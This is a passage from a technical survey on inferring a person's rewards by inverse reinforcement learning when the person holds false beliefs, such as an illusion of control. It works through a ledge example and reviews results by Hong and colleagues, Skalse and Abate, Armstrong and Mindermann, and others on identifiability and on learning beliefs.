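Hong and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, every refinement of the model makes the inferred reward more accurate, but an upper limit on the error doesn't imply this. Suppose the observer wrongly assumes both 0.8 and β = 2, and so infers that the goal is worth 4.75. Correcting only β, to 1, raises the inferred value to 5.75, which is further from the truth because the two errors had partly cancelled out. The divergence also rises, from 0.13 to 0.18, so the example is consistent with the theorem. But someone improving a model one part at a time can't measure the divergence, because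 that would require knowing the person's true reward.

### What the bound gives for false beliefs

Hong and colleagues then apply the theorem to beliefs about transitions. Their Corollary 4 is:

E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ] ≤ [ 2 |A| R / (1 − γ)² ] × Δ

|A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. Δ measures how far the assumed transition function is from the believed one, by adding up the differences in probability over all next states and taking the worst case over states and actions. If the person believes the slip probability is 0.1 and the observer assumes 0.3, the intended state accounts for a difference of 0.2 and the unintended states for another 0.2, so Δ is 0.4.

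The grids have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the factor in front of Δ is 2 × 5 × 3 / 0.02², or 75,000. With a Δ of 0.4, the corollary limits the divergence to 30,000. Multiplying this by 2/c gives the limit on the squared error, but the candidate rewards run from 1 to 4, so the squared error can never be more than 9. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01, the observer would need to know the believed slip probability to within about 0.00000007.

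The factor is so large because 1/(1 − γ), which is 50, appears in it twice. It appears once because the proof allows for the maximum reward at every future step, and again because the proof allows the effect of the false belief to build up from step to step.

The corollary's limit on the reward error can also shrink more slowly than the error itself. The corollary limits the square of the reward error to a multiple of Δ, so making Δ a hundred times smaller makes the limit on the reward error only ten times smaller. At the fork, reducing the error in the assumed chance from 0.1 to 0.02 cuts the error in the goal's worth from 1.75 to 0.32, which is roughly in proportion. The corollary shows that, under its assumptions, the reward error disappears as the assumed beliefs approach the real ones, but an observer can't use it to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

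### Tests in simulation and with people

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues used three versions of their grid, each with the waypoint in a different position. The observer knew everything except the reward for the goal, which was 3, and chose its estimate from 64 values. The researchers calculated exactly how often the simulated person would visit each state, so there was no sampling noise. They then lowered the slip probability the person believed in, but kept the true one at 30%. The observer still assumed the person's beliefs were accurate.

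The divergence between predicted and actual behaviour grew together with the reward error, and small divergences always came with small reward errors. In one grid, the same false belief caused both a larger divergence and a larger reward error than in the others. The divergence is therefore a more reliable warning of reward error than the error in the assumed odds. This fits the examples of the ledge and the staircase, where the same illusion changed behaviour a lot in one place and hardly at all in the other.

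In the Lunar Lander game, the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. A player who overestimates the power of the engines uses too little thrust and lands short of the pad, so an observer who ignored this false belief could conclude that the player was aiming for a nearer spot. With 10,000 observations in each data set, small divergences between the model and the player again came with small errors in the inferred reward. The result was similar for players who were still learning the game. None of these players were wrong about chance, so the results are evidence about false beliefs in general and only indirect evidence about the illusion of control.

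Ten members of the researchers' own laboratory also played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled games, then used this program as the person to be modelled. The observer's model followed the imitation program with probability α and a near-optimal player otherwise. As α rose, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

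This tests real human errors, but it makes improving the model look easier than it is. Each increase in α mixes in more of the exact policy the observer is trying to model, so the divergence has to fall, and at α = 1 the model is perfect. A real observer doesn't have that policy and has to guess what people believe about gravity, and a wrong guess could make the model worse.

### Moving reward between outcomes

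In all of these experiments, a single number was unknown. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state, which leaves far more ways to explain the same behaviour. The most important one here is redistribution, the shifting of reward between an action's outcomes mentioned earlier. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ differ only by redistribution if, for every state and action:

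Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) r₁(s, a, s′) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) r₂(s, a, s′)

The person plans with P̂, the transition function they believe in. If they believe they have a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal from the ledge, adding 1 to the payoff for the goal and subtracting 9 from the payoff for falling doesn't change how much they value the ledge, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. But at the true probability of 0.7, the same change lowers the ledge's value by 2. The next table shows some of the payoffs that fit this person's behaviour equally well.

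| Worth of the goal | Worth of the fall | Ledge's value as the person sees it | Ledge's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −19 | 2.6 | −2.2 |
| 4 | −10 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

More generally, if the true chance of reaching the goal is p and the person believes it is q, the observer can add k(1 − q) to the goal's reward and subtract kq from the fall's reward. This leaves the ledge's value unchanged under the person's beliefs but changes its true value by k(p − q). Since k can be any number, the true value can also be any number unless p and q are equal.

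If a person thinks an outcome is impossible, its reward can change by any amount without affecting their plans. Someone who is certain they won't fall will behave the same whether a fall has a reward of −10 or −10,000. A stronger illusion of control makes it harder to infer from a person's behaviour how bad a fall would be for them.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a person who steps right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, stepping right is worth 1 on average, stepping left −1, and stepping up or down 0, so an observer can't tell them apart from the person's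 behaviour. But if the ground stops being slippery, a person with the second reward function should go left. The observer has the same problem if the ground was never slippery and the person only believed it was.

### Why no error is small enough

To turn this into a general result, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of how much two reward functions differ. They reject the distance between parameters, which Hong and colleagues use, because doubling every reward changes the parameters without changing which policies are better, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but favour opposite policies. Their measure ignores any change that leaves the ranking of policies the same. It runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones, and it is small exactly when optimising the wrong reward can lose only a small share of the difference in true reward between the best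 and worst policies.

Two of Skalse and Abate's theorems cover errors in the transition function. If the observer's transition function differs at all from the one the person plans with, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward (Theorem 62), or even to be less than 0.5 away from it (Theorem 73). Both theorems apply to any behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes perfect optimality, the Boltzmann rule and causal entropy maximisation, whether the person's beliefs are true or false.

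The figure is 0.5 because, if the person's beliefs are false, their behaviour fits two reward functions that rank policies in opposite ways in the real world. These two reward functions are at a distance of 1 from each other, so the one the observer chooses can't be closer than 0.5 to both.

This argument holds even if the observer makes no mistake, because an observer who assumes exactly 0.9 still has to choose between the same two reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove this separately for rewards that an observer infers under one transition function and uses under another. The guarantee holds only if the person's beliefs, the observer's assumptions and the truth all match.

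Other errors are less serious. An observer who uses the wrong β still ranks every policy correctly, because the mistake only rescales the rewards. An observer using a Boltzmann model also infers the right optimal policy for anyone who, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other. Someone with a mild illusion of control can meet this condition. A person whose belief is 0.75 takes the ledge on 38% of walks, so an observer who assumes accurate beliefs will correctly conclude that the safe path is better at this fork. But any false belief, however small the error, would make the person prefer the wrong path under some payoffs.

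### How both results can be true

Suppose the person believes the probability is 0.701 when it is actually 0.7. Redistribution would make the ledge as good as the safe path at the true probability only if the goal were worth −355 and the fall 831. Under Skalse and Abate's theorems, these rewards are a possible explanation of the person's behaviour, though no sensible observer would believe it. Hong and colleagues' experiments exclude such rewards from the start by fixing every reward but one.

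An observer doesn't need to know that much to rule out absurd explanations. Suppose they have unlimited data and know the person's belief exactly, but otherwise know only that each payoff is between −20 and 20, that the safe path is worth 1 and that β is 1. The table shows how much the true value of the ledge could still vary for people whose real payoffs are 4 and −10.

| Believed chance of reaching the goal | Lowest possible true value | Highest possible true value |
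|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | −0.87 | 1.80 |
| 0.80 | −1.45 | 3.55 |
| 0.90 | −2.42 | 6.47 |

If the believed chance is between 0.7 and about 0.73, every possible value is below 1, so the observer can confidently recommend the safe path. The uncertainty grows steadily with the false belief, without the sudden jump that Theorem 73 might suggest. But when the believed chance is 0.9, the observer still can't tell which path is better, so limits on the payoffs are least helpful for the most harmful illusions.

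Skalse and Abate also consider restricting rewards to depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Reward then can't be redistributed between next states, so their theorems may no longer apply. At the fork, however, the same problem arises one step later. Suppose the person receives 4 on leaving the goal, or −10 on leaving the foot of the ledge. Each payoff now depends only on where the person is. But, ignoring discounting, adding 1 to the goal payoff and subtracting 9 from the ledge payoff still makes no difference to someone who believes they have a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal. Skalse and Abate note that this kind of redistribution can still be possible under the restriction when it is combined with potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps.

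Fixing all but one of the rewards solves the problem if the fixed values are right. An observer who assumes that the fall is worth −10 infers that the goal is worth 4, and advises the person to avoid the ledge. If the goal is really worth 3 and the fall −1, the person behaves the same way, but the ledge is worth 1.8 and following the advice lowers their reward by 0.8 per walk. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate reward functions helps only if the true one is among them.

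The two teams also measure harm differently. Suppose the goal is worth 5.6, the fall is worth −10 and the person believes they have a 0.71 chance of reaching the goal by the ledge. The ledge then seems to them to be worth 1.08, so they slightly prefer it to the safe path, which is worth 1. An observer who assumes their beliefs are accurate will recommend the ledge, although its true value is 0.92. Ranking the two paths the wrong way round is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's measure, but following the advice loses only 0.08 per walk.

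The same difference explains another of their negative results, that no continuous behavioural model is safe against small errors in the observed policy. A person who values the ledge at 0.01 more than the safe path takes it on 50.25% of walks, and one who values it at 0.01 less takes it on 49.75%. An observer would need about 40,000 walks to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Until then the observer may well give the wrong advice, but this would lower either person's reward by only 0.01 per walk. Looking only at people with large rewards doesn't remove such cases, because a reward function can be large for reasons that don't affect any choice, such as a constant added to every payoff.

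Hong and colleagues bound an average error, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every true reward function and every inferred one that fits the data. They show that when the transition function is wrong, every true reward function has another that fits the same behaviour but ranks policies very differently. This other function may be peculiar, though, like the one that made a fall worth 831. Skalse and Abate suggest that if true rewards are usually simple, and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, the inferred reward will probably be close to the truth. This requires the behavioural model to be robust among simple rewards, which someone would have to check for each problem.

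A Bayesian observer can express such a preference through the prior, but watching the person can't correct it. If the observer starts out thinking payoffs of 4 and −10 are twice as likely as payoffs of 3 and −1, they will still think so after watching a million walks by a person who believes their chance of not falling is 0.9. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data. At this fork, one reliable fact about how bad a fall would be for the person is enough to decide between the two pairs of payoffs, if the observer also knows what the person believes.

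## Learning a person's beliefs and rewards together

An observer who sees someone take the ledge on 83% of walks can work out that it seems to be worth 2.6 to them. With q for the believed chance of reaching the goal, g for the goal and f for the fall:

qg + (1 − q)f = 2.6

This is one equation with three unknowns. Watching the person on other ledges doesn't help by itself, because they may hold a different belief about each one. Ten ledges with the same goal and the same fall give ten equations with twelve unknowns (ten beliefs and two payoffs).

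The gap grows with the size of the problem. Rawat and Rust count |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers in a policy for |S| states and |A| actions. They count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| in the discount factor, rewards and believed transition probabilities behind it. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the size that Chan and colleagues used, behaviour supplies 10 numbers and the observer needs 211. (The true figure is 20 lower, because the probabilities for each action must add up to 1.)

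### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem isn't only a shortage of equations. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes any false beliefs, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person does in every state, so more data can't help.

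Their argument begins with a theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. For example, someone who always takes the ledge might do so no matter what they wanted.

An assistant that knows nothing about the rewards risks a large loss. Suppose it must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1. The one it picks could be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin to choose, its average loss is at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

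The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and would act this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
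- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

The program for the true explanation also has to generate the person's behaviour, so a program for any of these three can copy it and add a few lines. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, the absurd ones would be almost as simple. The same is true of a fourth, which reverses both the true rewards and the planner. Under this fourth explanation, the person at the fork values the goal at −4, the safe path at −1 and the fall at 10, and is perfectly bad at getting what they want, so an assistant that accepted it would push them off the ledge.

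In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The true explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and behaviour alone doesn't settle who is right.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. The single-character language would be of little practical help anyway, since designing it would require knowing the true explanation.

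A more useful reply is that observers know something about planners. An observer can assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational and cares about outcomes, which excludes all four explanations and leaves only the beliefs open. But a version of the reversal can come back through the beliefs. Suppose someone already on the ledge can steer towards the goal or towards the drop, and believes that each attempt slips with probability s. For this person, the two actions differ in value by:

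(1 − 2s)(g − f)

Someone who prefers the goal by 14 and believes s is 0.1 gets a difference of 11.2, and so does someone who prefers the fall by 14 and believes s is 0.9, meaning that the steering works backwards. The observer can exclude the second person by assuming that people expect their actions to succeed more often than not. This assumption is mild, but no amount of behaviour could confirm it. It also doesn't exclude someone who knows that s is really 0.3 and prefers the goal by 28, which again gives 11.2, so the observer still can't tell an illusion of control from a stronger preference.

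Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that observers need extra assumptions, which they call normative. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. They argue against simply using the person's own account of their mistakes, because people's judgements of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. This is a good reason to treat such accounts as fallible evidence, but not to ignore them.

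### Tasks with known rewards

The observer can get the missing information from a task in which they already know what the person wants. Suppose the observer hangs a net under the ledge and removes the goal. The person can try to cross for a payment worth 10, or accept a smaller payment for staying put. Someone who believes their chance of crossing is 0.9 will be undecided when the smaller payment is worth 9, whatever their β. If the observer knows that a fall without the net is worth −10, they can then apply the 0.9 to the original ledge, solve 0.9g − 1 = 2.6, and find that the goal is worth 4.

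This works only if removing the net doesn't change the belief and the person cares only about the payment. Someone who thinks their chance of winning is 0.76 but values winning through their own performance 18% more would also be undecided at about 9.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm for larger problems. It takes a person's actions on several tasks with known rewards and looks for the believed transition function P̂ that best explains them. It does so by minimising:

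−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [ Q(s, a) − Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ) ]²

The first term is small when the values Q predict the person's actions. The second is small when Q matches what a person with beliefs P̂ would calculate, and the constant ρ sets the weight of this term. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share the same P̂. The algorithm adjusts Q and P̂ together, so it doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for every set of beliefs it considers.

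A single task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs, because if the person is always trying to reach the same target, the algorithm may infer that they think every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also try assuming that the person may confuse actions with one another but believes only in effects that some mixture of the real actions could have.

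That restriction would prevent the algorithm from detecting an illusion of control. On the ledge with steering, one action actually reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Any mixture of the two gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the algorithm could never infer that a person believes the probability is 0.9.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with wrong beliefs about which direction each button moved them. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. A standard method for inferring rewards failed when it assumed the people's beliefs were accurate but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Nothing in this grid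 was random, and a person who has mixed up the buttons doesn't necessarily overestimate their control.

The team also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. Their actions suited a slower version of the game better than the real one. An assistant used this finding to work out where players expected each button press to take them, then chose the action that came closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

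This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs were right. The assisted craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, which would help someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version. They didn't infer rewards from these players. The game's physics also involved no chance, so the study doesn't test overestimated control of uncertain outcomes.

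In professional tennis, the reward is known without an experimenter setting it, because players want to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how top players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They looked for beliefs that would make these choices sensible, such as beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does. They also estimated the real chances from the results. According to those estimates, Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

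The beliefs they inferred depended on how far ahead they assumed the players were planning. If Andy Murray plans for the whole service game, his serves to Djokovic imply that he believes he has a 58% chance of winning it, when he actually won 72%. If he plans only to the end of the current point, the implied chance is 72%, which matches his actual win rate. The whole-game model fitted best for only one of the ten pairings studied most closely. So even an observer who knows the reward can mistake short-sighted planning for pessimism. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on distinguishing an inability to optimise from false beliefs.

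The players don't appear to overestimate their control under either assumption. The inferred beliefs make the three directions look almost equally good, although the results suggest they are not. Players with these beliefs would underestimate how much their choice of direction matters.

Part of this result may come from the method. Players vary their serves to stay unpredictable, but the fitted models allow for very little random error, so the models can explain the variety only if the directions seem about equally good to the players. Anderson and colleagues also fit the same probabilities to both the serves and their results. This pulls the inferred beliefs towards the truth, so the players' real errors may be larger than the inferred ones.

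### Beliefs with only a few unknowns

Another approach is to assume that a person's beliefs have a known form with a few unknown numbers, then infer those numbers along with the rewards. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does this for foraging animals, which it models as acting optimally under possibly incorrect assumptions about the world. Inverse rational control infers both beliefs and rewards, whereas IRL usually takes beliefs as known and a related field, inverse optimal control, takes rewards as known. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) states the method's main restriction, which is that it assumes the agent knows the basic structure of the task but not the values of its parameters.

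For the illusion of control, the unknown number could be the sharpening exponent n. If the same n applies to every ledge, three ledges are enough to find n, g and f. Suppose a person with n = 2.59 walks ledges where the goal is always worth 4 and the fall −10. The last column shows the best an observer could do after fitting the first and third ledges if they assumed the person's beliefs were accurate.

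| True chance of reaching the goal | Ledge chosen | Predicted with n = 1, goal 11, fall −17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 83% |

The middle ledge makes it possible to detect the bias. With accurate beliefs, apparent value would rise by the same amount from each ledge to the next. The power formula leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged but raises 0.6 to 0.74 and 0.7 to 0.90, so apparent value rises by 3.4 from the first ledge to the second and by only 2.2 from the second to the third.

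If the assumed form is wrong, the observer can infer the wrong beliefs and rewards without any warning. Suppose the person divides every slip probability by three instead of following the power formula. They then take the three ledges on 66%, 76% and 83% of walks. An observer who uses the power formula will find a perfect fit with n = 1, a goal worth 4 and a fall worth −0.67. The observer will conclude that the person has no illusion of control, despite having allowed for one.

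*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) reports that the method recovered a simulated agent's rewards and the dynamics it assumed. The test concerned false assumptions in general, not overestimated control. The test also couldn't show whether real people's beliefs have the assumed form, and the paper presents real behavioural data as the next step.

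### Changing the world instead of the person

An observer may be able to watch the same person in several environments. For someone with accurate beliefs, this can work very well. If such a person walks one ledge with a 0.7 chance of success and another with a 0.5 chance, the observer has two equations:

0.7g + 0.3f = −0.2

0.5g + 0.5f = −3

Their only solution is a goal worth 4 and a fall worth −10. Rawat and Rust describe a general result of this kind by Cao and colleagues, who proved that the rewards can be identified up to a constant from two environments whose transition functions differ enough. They also cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues that an inferred reward function can transfer to new environments under weaker conditions, even if it isn't fully identified.

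Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments an observer should choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their algorithm tries every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks the one expected to add the most information. They prove that, with enough rounds, the loss from using the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

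Their measure of information is how sharply the person's behaviour responds to a change in the rewards. At a fork, this is greatest when the person finds the choice difficult. Someone with accurate beliefs takes the original ledge on 23% of walks, but would take a ledge with a 0.8 chance of success on 55%. The observer would therefore learn roughly 1.8 times as much about the worth of the goal from each walk at a fork with the second ledge.

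If the person has an illusion of control, an observer who assumes their beliefs are accurate would choose the less useful ledge. With n = 2.59, the person takes the second ledge on 93% of walks because they believe success is almost certain. Their choices there reveal only about half as much as their choices at the original fork.

Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally for the true dynamics. They extend their guarantees to suboptimal experts, with an additional error proportional to the suboptimality. But their method doesn't infer what the expert believes, and they don't study overestimated control.

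The observer needs environments where the person is unlikely to be wrong about the probabilities. Watching them on more ledges would not be enough if they divide every slip probability by three, because the same wrong rewards would fit their behaviour on all of them. A wide bridge that always leads to the goal has no risk of slipping for them to underestimate. A person who crosses it 95% of the time, instead of taking a safe path worth 1, values the goal at about 4. A choice between a certain fall and a certain loss would reveal the value they place on a fall in the same way. That choice should be hypothetical, since people can compare outcomes without experiencing them. The observer could then return to the original ledge, where the only remaining unknown is the person's believed chance of slipping.

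### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying the bias. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's whole planner, which turns a map and a reward function into behaviour. They then adjusted the rewards until the network's output matched the observed behaviour.

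Because of the impossibility argument, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude a person whose rewards and planning are both reversed, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts its planning and the inferred rewards together.

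Shah and colleagues tested this method directly on overestimated control, using simulated people in 14-by-14 grids where moves sometimes went sideways. The "overconfident" people overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, as the power formula does when n is above 1, and they took short routes past dangerous squares. The observer saw 8,000 of their policies. In the version with known rewards, it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

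The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

| How the observer models the person | Overconfident | Overconfident, with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, no bias assumed | 97.5% | 8.7% |
| Network trained on optimal people | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational people | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Network trained on the biased people, some rewards known | 82.1% | 79.2% |
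| Network started as optimal, then adjusted | 86.7% | 86.3% |

When overconfident people acted without noise, an exact planner that ignored their bias did best. With noise, the adjusted network had the highest score, but its lead over the network trained on Boltzmann-rational people was within the margin of error. Knowing some of the rewards didn't help in either case. The adjusted network's one advantage was that it did about equally well in both cases, while each method with a fixed assumption failed or did worse in one of them.

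Across all 12 kinds of simulated people, the two learning methods averaged 89.5% and 86.4%, against 79.7% for the network that assumed Boltzmann-rationality and 67.0% for the one that assumed optimality. Much of the gain came from people with other biases, especially noisy people who discount the future inconsistently. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For unbiased people without noise, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned ones scored between 86% and 89%.

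The score also penalises only lightly the errors that matter most on the ledge. In these grids, an observer who finds the most rewarding square can score nearly as well as possible by sending the person there and keeping them on it. The observer could seriously misjudge how bad the dangerous squares are and still lose little, provided the best route avoids them.

When the network learned rewards and planning together without first imitating an optimal planner, the rewards it inferred for the overconfident people earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet it predicted their actions in new grids with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the version that started as optimal. This illustrates the impossibility argument, because choosing between the two versions by their predictions would have selected the one with worse rewards.

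### Comparing, asking and correcting

Observers can also learn from how people judge behaviour they watch. Suppose someone sees two short clips, one of a walker stepping onto the ledge and one of a walker stepping onto the safe path. Neither walker has received any reward yet, so someone who prefers the first clip must be relying on their beliefs about what will probably happen next. An observer who counts only the rewards within the clips will conclude that the person likes ledges.

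Complete clips avoid this difficulty. A comparison between a walker who has reached the goal and one who has finished the safe path depends on the two payoffs, because nothing is left to chance. Comparisons with a walker who has fallen show the payoff of falling. Once the observer knows the payoffs, they can use the unfinished clips to infer how likely the person thinks success is. In 2024 Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy analysed how to separate goals from beliefs in choices between partial paths, using a model in which people add an estimate of future reward to the reward so far. In 2020 Ze Gong and Yu Zhang proposed inferring a person's rewards together with their biased beliefs about a robot's dynamics, from the person's ratings of its behaviour. Both papers address false beliefs in general, not overestimated control specifically.

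A simpler approach may be to ask the person for their chance of crossing, and even an imperfect answer can be useful. If the person believes 0.9 but reports 0.85, an observer who knows the fall is worth −10 will estimate the goal's value at 4.8. If they report 0.95, the estimate is 3.3. Both are much closer to the true value of 4 than the 8 the observer would infer by assuming the person believes 0.7. But people who like being in control can overstate their chances, and a person may know one probability and plan with another, as people in the experiment by Lei and colleagues seem to have done.

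The observer could instead correct the belief before the person acts. If the person accepts that the true chance is 0.7, they will take the ledge on 23% of walks, and ordinary IRL will give the right answer. Comparing their behaviour before and after the correction also reveals the earlier belief. Correcting the belief first protects the person too, because they learn the odds before risking a fall. Reddy and colleagues describe work in which Anna Rafferty and others first infer students' misunderstandings from how they act in settings such as educational games, then use these to give personalised hints.

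A correction may only partly work. Someone who hears that 30% of walkers fall may accept the figure for other people but think their own balance is better. If the correction moves their belief from 0.9 to 0.8, they will take the ledge on 55% of walks. An observer who assumes they now believe 0.7 will infer a goal worth 6, which removes only half the original error. The experiment by Shaheen and colleagues showed that statements can shift beliefs about a risk, but not that they can correct an illusion people already have. The observer can check whether a correction worked by offering the bet on the ledge with the net again. Someone who has fully accepted the true odds, and cares only about the payment, will now be undecided when the payment for staying put is worth 7 instead of 9.
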